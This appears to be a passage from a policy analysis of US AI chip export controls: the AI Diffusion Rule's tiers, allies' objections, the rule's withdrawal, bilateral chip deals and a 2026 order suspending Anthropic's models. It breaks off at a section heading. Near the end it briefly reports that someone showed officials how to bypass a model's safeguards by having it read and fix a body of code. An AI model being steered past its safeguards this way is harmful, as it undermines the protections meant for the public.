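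Chinese companies work hard to get American chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that 24 percent of China's AI computing power came from renting chips abroad and another 22 percent from smuggled Nvidia chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department licensed the sale of nearly 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. That exceeds Huawei's full-year target for the 950PR, although it is unclear how many of the licensed chips shipped. These figures partly reflect a shortage, since a company that cannot get enough American or Chinese chips will buy both. Still, a Malaysian company that can buy Nvidia chips legally has less reason to choose Huawei than a Chinese company does.

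### Sales outside China

In July 2025, Huawei was offering its older 910B chips, in the low thousands, to possible customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It had none of its better 910C chips to spare for export, but offered remote access to a system in China that used them. Bloomberg's sources knew of no completed deals. The Emiratis had shown no interest, while one source described the Saudi talks as advanced. The two Gulf states had recently agreed to buy well over a million chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

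Huawei's offers were too small to replace the chips that the caps would have restricted. In Malaysia, for example, it had pursued a deal for about 3,000 Ascend chips. If a 910B has half the computing power of the two-die 910C, that many 910Bs would equal about 1,200 H100s, which is less than one buyer's yearly small-order allowance under the AI Diffusion Rule.

The opponents' best evidence came in September 2026. The Malaysian government was seriously considering Huawei's 910C chips for a $494 million national AI project, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. If it chose them, Malaysia's would be the first government known to have officially picked Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei was also trying to win a contract for an Egyptian government data center, and the Trump administration was preparing a competing offer.

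Malaysia wanted more control over its national data, and no American quota was in force. This suggests that a government may choose Huawei for reasons that would remain if the caps were dropped. In the model, independence from Washington raises the value of the alternative, even if its chips are worse. Washington can also lower that value, and tried to in 2025 by warning that anyone using Huawei's 910C might be violating US export rules.

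However, Malaysia has not rejected American conditions. On December 1, 2026, The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reported that Malaysia's deputy trade minister had promised to comply with US rules for data centers with American chips, and that the government had told local operators to do the same. A country can accept the supplier's terms for its commercial data centers and still buy Chinese chips for a project it considers sensitive.

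The same article shows the limits of a model that predicts only whether a buyer will agree. A server rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai. Taiwan's Gigabyte said it had legally shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer under an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations. Gigabyte had asked the customer for an explanation. A buyer that expects nobody to check can sign whatever the supplier asks, because a duty it plans to ignore is almost no burden.

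### Chinese clouds, open models and diplomacy

A buyer can also turn to China without importing chips, by using a Chinese cloud service. The Semiconductor Industry Association cited news reports that Alibaba was offering more AI models and tools to cloud customers abroad, and that Huawei had opened a data center in Egypt and released an Arabic language model. These reports show that Chinese companies were expanding, but not how many customers they had won or what chips they used. Alibaba and ByteDance have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, so a Chinese cloud service may well depend on American hardware.

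Glueck expected foreign customers to build their AI systems around open models such as DeepSeek's and run them on Chinese clouds. But customers can use these models without Chinese clouds. Although DeepSeek optimized its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, it published the weights in standard formats that also work with Nvidia's software, so a Thai company can download the model and buy American chips to run it. The popularity of Chinese models abroad weakens the American lead in software, but it could increase demand for Nvidia's products.

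At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Such an organization would not make chips, but it could appeal to governments that had no part in writing the AI Diffusion Rule. It might also lead to training, loans or data-center projects that make a Chinese offer more attractive.

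### What the latest figures support

The rule's defenders were right that Huawei could not have supplied more than a small part of the middle tier in 2025, even if it had exported all its new chips. By late 2026, a government determined to use Chinese chips could probably get enough for one national project, if it was willing to pay more and accept weaker hardware. That falls far short of Glueck's prediction that most of the world market would go to China.

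The opponents' argument about the longer term is harder to dismiss. When Washington cuts Chinese companies off from Nvidia, they order more chips from Huawei. That leaves Huawei fewer chips to export, but the orders also pay for new factories. SMIC aims to increase its production of advanced chips fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. If it succeeds and Chinese demand does not absorb the increase, Huawei will be able to fill foreign buyers' orders instead of only sending samples, and the United States will have to lighten its conditions or offer buyers more in return for accepting them.

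## What the states in the middle tier objected to

In their complaints between January and May 2025, ministers from middle-tier countries wanted to know why Washington had ranked their countries below others and how they could get the same access as France or Japan. They hardly mentioned Chinese chips.

The European Commission objected on January 13, the day BIS announced the rule. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* expressed concern about restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". The two commissioners, responsible for technology and trade, argued that selling to the whole EU without limits served the United States' own economic and security interests, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and hoped to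 resolve them with the next one.

The commissioners wanted the US to trust every EU member state. They did not dispute that the US had the right to restrict chip exports and to decide which countries to trust.

### How the list divided the EU and NATO

The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 EU members that faced limits: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Austria, Luxembourg and Portugal. The rule also divided NATO, with only 13 of its 32 members in the first tier: Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) warned that treating EU members and NATO allies unequally could strain the transatlantic partnership.

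The line between the tiers also looked like one between old and new members of the EU and NATO. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, a note for a Polish foreign policy institute, Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) pointed out that all 13 countries that had joined the EU since 2004 were in the middle tier. Ten of the 14 older members were in the first tier. All 14 countries that joined NATO between 1999 and 2020 were in the middle tier, and all had once had communist governments. Ireland, a neutral country outside NATO, was in the first tier.

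BIS may never have looked at accession dates, but a minister in Warsaw or Vilnius could easily see the list as a judgment that newer allies were less reliable. BIS had published nothing about individual countries to correct that impression.

### A border inside the single market

Companies in the EU can normally sell goods to each other across national borders as freely as within one country. In a February question to the Commission, members of the European Parliament said the rule challenged this single market by sorting member states into tiers, and endangered the EU's common approach to AI.

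The certificate for first-tier buyers would have let a German company buy any number of chips, but only if it promised not to pass them to a company outside the first tier without BIS's permission. It would therefore have needed American approval to sell a server to a customer in Prague. EU law generally prohibits Germany and Czechia from restricting trade with each other, but it does not bind the United States. Under the headquarters test, a seller would also have needed a license to supply an Austrian company's data center in Munich, but not a German company's next door.

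The rule would also have restricted how EU countries shared supercomputers. According to the OECD, the Commission adopted a plan in April 2025 that included "AI Factories", public supercomputers with up to 25,000 advanced processors, open to researchers and companies across the EU. If the processors were H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, the largest of these machines could perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days. A Polish company would have needed BIS's permission to train a closed model with that much computation on a machine in Finland, while a Finnish company would not. Few users would get a whole supercomputer for four months, so in 2025 this restriction mattered more in principle than in practice.

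A defender of the list could reply that open borders are a reason for caution, because chips that move freely within the EU are only as safe as the weakest national enforcement. EU members share one regulation on exports of sensitive goods, but national authorities issue the licenses and prosecute violations. However, BIS let ten members buy without limit and relied mainly on buyers' promises to keep chips from crossing borders that have no customs checks. That arrangement burdened honest companies but would not have stopped a smuggler from driving chips from Germany to a neighboring country.

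### Asking for the reasons

BIS had given two general reasons for its choice of first-tier countries, but governments left out of that tier could not find out why. Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior trade official at the Commission, told a parliamentary committee on February 19 that the United States "has simply not given us an explanation for their choice", as reported in Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy for responding to Donald Trump's trade threats*. The Commission had asked for one, and some committee members were annoyed that it still could not tell them why the rule treated member states differently.

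Poland got no clear explanation on its own either. In March, Dariusz Standerski, its deputy minister for digital affairs, said that the Biden administration had been "unable to provide us with a specific reason", according to a Reuters story republished by Froggyweb. Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, asked whether Washington had security concerns or wanted to slow Switzerland's development, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. A newspaper also asked him whether the United States had first listed Switzerland as trustworthy and then removed it. He answered many of the interview's questions evasively and referred to ongoing talks, according to Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*.

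Israel may have had a better idea of what Washington wanted. Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* linked Israel's middle-tier ranking to its failure to pass rules that the United States had requested since 2021 to stop technology leaking to China. The two countries had begun work on an agreement about sharing AI and quantum technology that would have covered export restrictions and investment monitoring. The Israeli government fell before signing it, and the next government did not make it a priority.

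Globes thought Israel, Switzerland and the excluded EU members had a lack of such laws in common. This is plausible for Israel but less so for the EU, because Austria, which was excluded, and Germany, which was not, apply the same export regulation. Uneven enforcement could explain the EU split, but BIS published no assessment of any country's enforcement.

PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) reports that Poland also objected to the lack of consultation. Krzysztof Gawkowski, a deputy prime minister and the minister for digital affairs, said the United States had not informed Poland of its decision, and his ministry's press office said the ministry had not been consulted. Gawkowski called the decision "incomprehensible" and said it showed that Washington did not understand it had a loyal ally. Two days after BIS announced the rule, the US ambassador met a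 Polish deputy foreign minister and promised technical and political consultations. Poland could then argue about its place on the list, but only after BIS had designed it.

### Whether most buyers would have noticed

The Biden administration responded to worries about shortages by saying that very few buyers would face a limit. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below the small-order limit of about 1,700 H100s, and BIS stressed that these orders did not count toward a country's allocation.

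The White House was probably right about the number of orders, but that number is a poor guide to where the chips go. If 99 buyers order 100 chips each and one buyer orders 40,000, 99 percent of the orders are below the limit, but the one order above it accounts for 80 percent of the chips. National plans are a better test, because governments were most worried about large projects.

Several such plans were public at the time. Israel intended to build a supercomputer with 1,000 graphics processors for universities and companies, according to The Jerusalem Post. Standerski expected Poland to use less than 10 percent of its limit in 2025, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025). Switzerland had bought the 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips in its Alps supercomputer too early for them to count toward the quota, but the chips in a replacement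 would have counted. India's government planned to provide 10,000 to 18,000 processors through its IndiaAI Mission, according to Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?* (2025). The largest project was a private one-gigawatt data center that the Indian conglomerate Reliance and Nvidia planned to build in Gujarat. The rule might harm that project, according to Outlook Business' *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission*.

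The table compares these plans with the limits, treating each processor as one H100. The Reliance comparison uses an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of server and cooling power.

| Plan | Chips | Compared with the small-order limit of 1,700 | Share of the basic quota of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's national supercomputer | 1,000 | Below it | 2% |
| Poland's expected use in 2025 | Under 5,000 | Depends on the number of buyers | Under 10% |
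| A replacement for Alps of the same size | 10,752 | 6 times | 22% |
| IndiaAI Mission | 10,000 to 18,000 | 6 to 11 times | 20 to 36% |
| The largest planned type of EU AI Factory | 25,000 | 15 times | 50% |
| Reliance data center | About 700,000 | About 400 times | 1,400% |

All the public projects would have fit within a single country's quota, though most would have needed a license. The Reliance data center would have exceeded even the limit for an approved operator, which was 320,000 H100 equivalents in 2027.

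BIS's quotas were ample for the hardware that governments already had, but the newer chips they were likely to buy next would have used up the quotas much faster. Nvidia's GB200, for example, combines two graphics processors, each with about 2.5 times the TPP of an H100. An AI Factory with 25,000 of these processors would have had the equivalent of about 63,000 H100s, more than a middle-tier country's basic quota.

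The rule's effect also depended on how a country organized its purchases. If a dozen unrelated Indian cloud companies each bought 1,500 of the IndiaAI Mission's 18,000 chips, none would need a license. If a ministry bought all 18,000, it would need a license and use up more than a third of the quota.

Some critics overlooked the exemption for small orders. The Swiss science organization CH++ estimated that Switzerland's quota would cover about 16,500 of the latest chips, and that the country's 20 largest companies could easily use 60 percent of it. But 60 percent of the quota is 474 million TPP, an average of 23.7 million per company, which is below the small-order limit of 26.9 million TPP a year. If the companies had bought roughly equal amounts, they would not have needed licenses or used any of the quota.

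An executive of an American chip company expected India to exceed 50,000 chips soon, according to Carnegie Endowment's (2025) summary of a discussion at a summit in India. That may have been a fair forecast of Indian demand, but not all of those chips would have counted toward the cap, and the executive's company would have gained from a higher cap.

Washington's reply was weakest on future access to chips. Switzerland's national supercomputing center had enough chips for now but was considering an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, and BIS had set quotas only through 2027. Marcel Salathé, who helps run the AI center at EPFL in Lausanne, told Swissinfo that people could not plan without knowing whether their orders would go through. The limit for small orders was also uncertain. In the spring of 2025, the Trump administration was considering lowering it to 500 H100s, according to Finance News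 Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs in pivot toward simpler trade regime*. At that level, Israel's 1,000-processor supercomputer would have needed a license.

Governments also worried that companies and skilled people would leave. Globes reported that Israeli ministries feared entrepreneurs would start AI companies in countries without limits. The Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) made a similar argument about foreign companies' engineering centers in India, which might have had to wait for authorization or do without chips once India reached its threshold. A company could decide to move while it still had enough chips, if it thought that it might run out in a few years and that a city in the first tier was just as good a place to work.

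### Objections that a better list could have met

Governments often made several complaints at once, but different changes would have been needed to meet them.

| Objection | Who raised it | What would have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington did not explain its criteria | The Commission, Poland, Switzerland | A published test that a country could pass |
| It treated allies unequally | The Commission, members of the European Parliament, Poland | A first tier that included the whole EU, or all of NATO |
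| Limits threatened national AI plans | Swiss researchers, Indian analysts, Israeli ministries | Larger quotas, set further ahead |
| It did not consult those affected | Poland | Talks before BIS wrote the rule |
| It gave the US authority over data centers and chips abroad | Indian analysts, an Israeli defense official | Conditions that the host country had agreed to, or none |

A revised list and larger quotas would have dealt with most of the first three objections, if Washington had been willing to explain its choices and to trust enforcement in all 27 EU countries.

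An exporter can issue even a generous list without warning, so consultation is a separate issue. If BIS had put Poland in the first tier without asking, Gawkowski would have had little reason to complain, but the next administration could have moved Poland down just as abruptly. CIJ Europe quotes Standerski as saying that the limits would not stop Polish AI development that year or the next, but that US decisions were arbitrary and "often detached from established trade rules", which made long-term planning uncertain.

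Only the last objection is to another state having authority at all. Colonel Elad Dvir, who heads the AI branch of Israel's Ministry of Defense, told the Israeli parliament that the country was moving away from "defense independence". His ministry expected that it would have to explain to Washington how it would use the processors. In India, the Takshashila Institution wrote that the rule would have undermined the country's goal of strategic autonomy in technology. A larger quota would not have resolved either concern, because Israel would still have had to explain its defense projects and India would still have depended on American permission.

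Piotr Sankowski, a Polish computer scientist who had led a state-funded AI center, concluded that middle-tier countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence" (quoted in Notes from Poland, *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries with restricted AI chip exports*, 2025). BIS did not prohibit such development outright, but even an approved operator in Poland would have had to ask the US government before training a closed frontier model.

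In public, governments complained about rank much more often than they raised objections of this kind. Poland, Switzerland and Israel all tried to get better treatment within the American system. First-tier countries also remained subject to US jurisdiction, and their companies had to sign promises to BIS, yet the Commission presented full access for every member as the solution. This suggests that many allies would have accepted some American conditions if the conditions had been the same for everyone. But the evidence is biased, because a government asking Washington for a favor is unlikely to question its authority in public.

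China objected on different grounds, calling the rule a "flagrant violation" of trade rules, according to Eunews. World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit export quotas but make an exception for national security, and the United States considers each country free to decide when that exception applies. The rule changed little about direct American sales to China and mainly closed routes through other countries. Rearranging the middle tier would not have satisfied Beijing, but the dispute among allies was useful to it. The day after the announcement, China Daily published *EU officials express concern over US restrictions on AI chip exports* (2025), a report on the Commission's complaint by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

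### What governments did about it

Poland lobbied to join the first tier. Gawkowski raised the matter with Vice President Vance at a Paris summit in February, and Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski discussed it with Secretary of State Rubio. By March, Standerski thought there was a "big chance" that Poland would succeed.

The Commission wanted the EU to act together. *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reports that it was collecting comments from member states for a single reply to BIS and had asked them to report any bilateral talks with Washington. It had reason to worry about separate deals. If Poland alone had been promoted, the first tier would have included 11 EU members instead of ten, and the single market would still have been divided. Gawkowski said that the United States should treat all EU countries alike, but his government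 could gain a great deal from an exception. By mid-February, the Commission's talks were on hold while the new administration decided on its AI policy.

Switzerland had no European Commission to negotiate for it, so its State Secretariat for Economic Affairs hired the American law firm Akin Gump to seek full access to AI chips, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reported in April. According to Swiss newspapers, the contract also covered possible lobbying against the 31 percent tariff that President Trump had just announced on Swiss goods.

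Israel sought a waiver while preparing for the new rules. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for Commerce Secretary, for the waiver in February, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025). Lutnick made no promises, and a senior official said the administration could not "start making exceptions right now" on a national security matter. Meanwhile, Israeli finance officials were discussing the arrangements Washington might require, and the Ministry of Defense sped up its purchases to get chips before the rules applied. This was sensible because purchases made before Israel needed a license would not have counted toward its quota.

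India's technology ministry began discussions with other parts of the government, and its electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of developing Indian graphics processors by 2029, two years after BIS's first quotas were due to end. India and the EU had reasons to build their own capacity before January 2025, so their plans were not responses to the rule alone. In the short term, the plans also required more American chips. Even so, Philippe Notton, who runs the European processor company SiPearl, called the controls "very good news" for his industry and hoped they would persuade politicians to invest in alternatives to American technology (Science|Business, *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions*).

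Public protest is a poor measure of how many governments objected. The Commission's statement covered Portugal and the Baltic states as well as Poland, so each of them could leave the complaint to it. Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had no such body to speak for them, and any of them might have preferred to bargain in private. A government that makes no public complaint may approve of a rule, expect it to disappear, or fear annoying a country it depends on for defense.

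When the Commerce Department announced in May that it would drop the rule, it made the same complaint as the allies. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status" (PAP, *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*). Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, praised the change, according to Israel National News. Sikorski called the affair "a storm in a teacup" and said Poland's quota had been five times what it needed, but added that "we were annoyed there were some categories and groups".

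Polish politicians soon argued over who deserved the credit. Some pointed to a recent meeting between Trump and the Polish presidential candidate Karol Nawrocki. Polish Radio's Washington correspondent, Marek Wałkuski, rejected this, noting that Reuters had reported in April that Trump saw chip policy as a bargaining tool in trade talks (Polish Radio, 2025). American companies had also been lobbying against the rule for months, so it is hard to tell how much the allies' protests contributed.

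## The withdrawal of May 2025 and the turn to country-by-country bargains

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. According to its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". American companies had been complaining for months about the rule's paperwork and its effect on innovation, while Poland and the European Commission had objected to second-tier status.

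Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries". He did not say what would make a country trusted, and Washington kept the right to decide. The European Commission welcomed the change, according to ABC News, and repeated that EU countries should be able to buy advanced chips without limits. A week earlier, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told a Senate hearing that the rule's message to 120 nations was that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI.

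President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week. Within hours of the announcement, Nvidia and AMD announced large chip sales to Saudi Arabia, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. The administration planned to replace the caps with bilateral agreements setting each country's export levels.

### Three warnings issued the same day

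BIS also published three guidance documents. The most far-reaching concerned Huawei's chips and relied on General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations, which forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, use or service a controlled item if they know that its history involves a violation of US export law. BIS reasoned that any Chinese chip this powerful was probably designed with American software or made on equipment derived from American technology, so US law applied to it. Whoever made it would then have needed a US license and probably did not have one. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a briefing from the law firm Switzerland had hired to lobby for chips, lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as models for which BIS presumed a violation.

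A buyer could avoid the problem by confirming with its supplier that BIS had authorized both the transfer of the chip's production technology to the factory and the shipment of the finished chip from it. Few of Huawei's customers could expect to get that confirmation. BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtained a chip only to analyze it, for example by taking it apart.

The law firm Steptoe stressed that the prohibition on using Huawei's Ascend chips applies anywhere in the world, even if no American is involved. The AI Diffusion Rule attached duties to American chips, but this warning put a duty on people who buy from an American company's competitor. A Malaysian operator with no Nvidia chips could still face US penalties for using Huawei's. Capacity Media described the announcement as a plan to declare that using Ascend chips anywhere would violate US export controls. BIS issued an updated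 press release three days later, and the version on its website refers only to "the risks" of using the chips.

Another document dealt with companies that help train AI models for Chinese firms. An exporter might need a license if it knew that a data center would use its chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed destination, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An American who provided services for such training might need one too. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a company could not protect itself by avoiding questions. The warning did not cover training an ordinary shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer. BIS also said it might add foreign companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations subject to special license requirements, for supporting the kind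 of training it warned about, even if they had broken no US rule.

The last document listed eleven signs that a customer might be diverting chips, such as a virtual office address or a data center operator that will not describe its infrastructure. BIS advised sellers to check who owned a new customer and to consider written assurances and audits. According to Akin, this advice applied especially to customers outside Country Group A:1, an existing list in the export regulations. So BIS still used a country list to decide where sellers should be more careful, but no longer to set quotas.

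### The rule that stayed in the code

The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that, despite the press release, the export regulations themselves had not changed, because BIS had not published a repeal. It thought companies could probably go back to the narrower license requirements in force before January 2025, and it considered the control on closed model weights to be "effectively" gone. The firm qualified all this as its understanding of what was "likely the case".

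A seller that relied on the press release was depending on an instruction to BIS's enforcement officials, which BIS could have withdrawn overnight. The license requirements would then have applied immediately, without a new rule or a comment period.

The instruction also left some of the rule's permissions in doubt. BIS did not say in its press release whether sellers could still use the small-order exception. This made no difference to buyers in Poland, who did not need a license once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. But buyers in Saudi Arabia had needed licenses since 2023, so the exception could have let a buyer there get 1,700 H100s a year without one.

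### What each buyer could bargain for

Negotiating with each buyer has some advantages over sorting countries into tiers. Officials can ask more of a government that wants half a million chips than of one that wants 5,000, and can set conditions that address a particular company's ties to China. They also don't have to publish a ranking that offends allies. Steptoe saw the withdrawal as an opportunity for countries outside the first tier to secure better access, and noted speculation that chips would become part of trade negotiations.

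But most of those countries had nothing left to negotiate. Poland and Switzerland went back to buying chips without licenses or quotas and gave nothing in return. Bargaining mattered mainly to countries that had needed licenses before 2025 and wanted a lot of chips, above all the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies' data centers in the country. Nvidia also announced an initial sale of 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements.

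For G42, the approval covered about a third of one year's share under the reported agreement. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 to 4 H100s, 35,000 of them are equivalent to 87,500 to 140,000 H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an approved operator could have had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025. The negotiated amount was close to what the rule would have allowed if BIS had approved G42 and Humain as operators, which was far from certain. An approval also sets only a maximum, since the seller still has to make and deliver the chips, and the announcements do not show how many have arrived.

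The most unusual term concerned investment rather than security. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, licenses for Nvidia and the American chipmaker Cerebras to supply the two countries reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on AI infrastructure at home. An earlier Tom's Hardware article mentioned this condition only for the UAE.

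Tom's Hardware overstated the burden of matching investment when it concluded that the condition would double a buyer's costs. The buyer owns what it builds in the United States and can earn money from it. Suppose an investor spends $1 billion on a data center at home and another $1 billion on an American one that returns 8 percent a year, when its next-best investment would have returned 10 percent. The condition costs the investor $20 million a year. The investor still has to raise twice as much money, which a sovereign wealth fund can do but a Chilean telecommunications company probably can't.

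Dollar-for-dollar matching would also put half of a buyer's spending on AI infrastructure in the United States, though it would not make the data center in Abu Dhabi any more secure. The AI Diffusion Rule had similarly required American cloud companies with universal status to keep half of their computing power in the United States. Biden's officials wanted to keep large clusters at home, and Trump's officials pursued much the same result with a foreign buyer's money.

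### Promoting exports and selling to China

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government can help selected groups with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The companies must still comply with export controls, so the program does not change who needs a license.

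The AI Diffusion Rule had used scarcity as leverage, while the exports program offered help with financing. A buyer that takes the whole package also becomes more dependent on American suppliers, because leaving would mean replacing its models and applications as well as its chips.

China, the main target of the controls, got better terms in January 2026. BIS began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to buyers in China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial. One condition is that the total computing power of a product shipped to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what American customers have received since its launch (Federal Register, 2026). If Americans had bought one million H200s, Chinese companies could buy up to 500,000, ten times the three-year quota Poland would have had under the Diffusion Rule.

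Exporters must also certify that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, and obtain the buyer's procedures for preventing military users from renting the chips. They must describe the buyer's physical security, but BIS set no standard comparable to FedRAMP High.

An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States before the shipment leaves. This requirement also brings in money, because a Taiwanese-made H200 owes a 25 percent tariff when it enters the country for testing. The tariff, which applies to certain imported chips, was announced the day after BIS released the rule. According to the law firm briefing published by Mondaq (2026), it essentially carries out Trump's December promise that the US government would get a quarter of the money from these sales. A shipment straight from Taiwan to China would avoid the tariff, but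 BIS would still apply a presumption of denial to the license application.

### Duties that grew with the cluster

In late February 2026, the Commerce Department sent a draft rule to other parts of the government for comment. The department wanted to formalize the approach behind its "historic Middle East agreements". The draft based a buyer's duties on how many chips the buyer planned to install. In the table, each GB300 again counts as 2.5 to 4 H100s.

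| Planned installation | H100 equivalents | What the buyer would face |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | Up to 2,500 to 4,000 | Faster approval of licenses |
| More than 1,000 but fewer than 200,000 | Up to 500,000 to 800,000 | Permission to apply for a license, disclosure of its business and how it uses the chips, and on-site inspections by US officials |
| 200,000 or more, owned by one organization in one country | At least 500,000 to 800,000 | Negotiations with Washington, security assurances from its government, and investment in American AI infrastructure |

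These terms would have applied to the 18 close partners as well. Poland could no longer have complained that Washington ranked it below Germany, but German companies would have lost their unlimited access. If the French government had planned a very large cluster, it would have had to give the kind of assurances the AI Diffusion Rule had sought only from countries outside the first tier.

Basing duties on size makes sense if large clusters are the main danger, and it spares officials from ranking countries. But the draft's highest threshold counted only the chips that one organization had in one country. A company with 190,000 GB300s in France and another 190,000 in Spain would have stayed below it in both. Two companies owned by the same government might each have stayed below it in the same country, depending on how BIS defined an organization.

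Inspecting every installation above 1,000 chips would also have taken many more inspectors. Congress's spending package for 2026 set aside at least $10 million for BIS to enforce restrictions on who uses advanced chips and for what. That could pay for some inspections, but would cover only a small share of them if hundreds of data centers around the world needed regular visits.

After news of the draft appeared, the Commerce Department denied that it was returning to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". The denial was fair in that the draft had no country tiers. But Tom's Hardware noted that the draft was more demanding in other ways, since the old rule had not required anyone to invest in the United States. In March, the draft disappeared from the government's public list of rules under review. An official told Reuters that it had only been an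 early draft. Tom's Hardware suspected that officials disagreed about how to balance security against American influence in the world market.

### The order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department extended export controls from chips to AI model access in a letter to Anthropic, which led the company to switch off its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular items. The department does not have to publish such a letter or ask for comments. The license requirement applied to access by any foreigner, even one who lived in the United States and worked for Anthropic.

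Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials how to bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a specific body of software code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic had just lost its best products, so it had a strong incentive to play down the danger, and outsiders could not easily check its account because the letter was not public. Tech Policy Press noted a single-source report that officials also worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos.

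The order did not last long, and it ended in another bargain, this time with one company. On June 26, the government let approved American organizations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos again. Four days later it withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards and on the release of future models.

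Graylin and Rosenwasser described the order in Lawfare as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train it. The AI Diffusion Rule had already put closed model weights on the control list, but BIS never enforced that control. Woodward and Rogoyski more precisely identified the new step in June as enforcement against access to a model that was already running.

A supplier has more immediate control over a model than over a chip. If Washington stops chip sales to a country, the data centers there keep running on the chips they already have. Fable's users, by contrast, lost access to the model the same day, and companies that had built it into their work had to stop mid-task. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

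Woodward and Rogoyski compared this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, even though it had been allied with the United States for decades. In their view, allies build alternatives because they can never fully believe a supplier's assurances.

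Two Washington think tanks expected customers to react similarly. CEPA argued that customers in Europe and Asia were already looking for less erratic suppliers, and that nobody can suddenly ban an open model. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggested that countries might turn to Chinese AI. Malaysia's interest in Huawei chips three months later fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence of the order's effect because Malaysia mainly wanted more control over its national data. China could also stop its companies from publishing their next models, although governments could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

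The government influenced access to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

### Bargains compared with tiers

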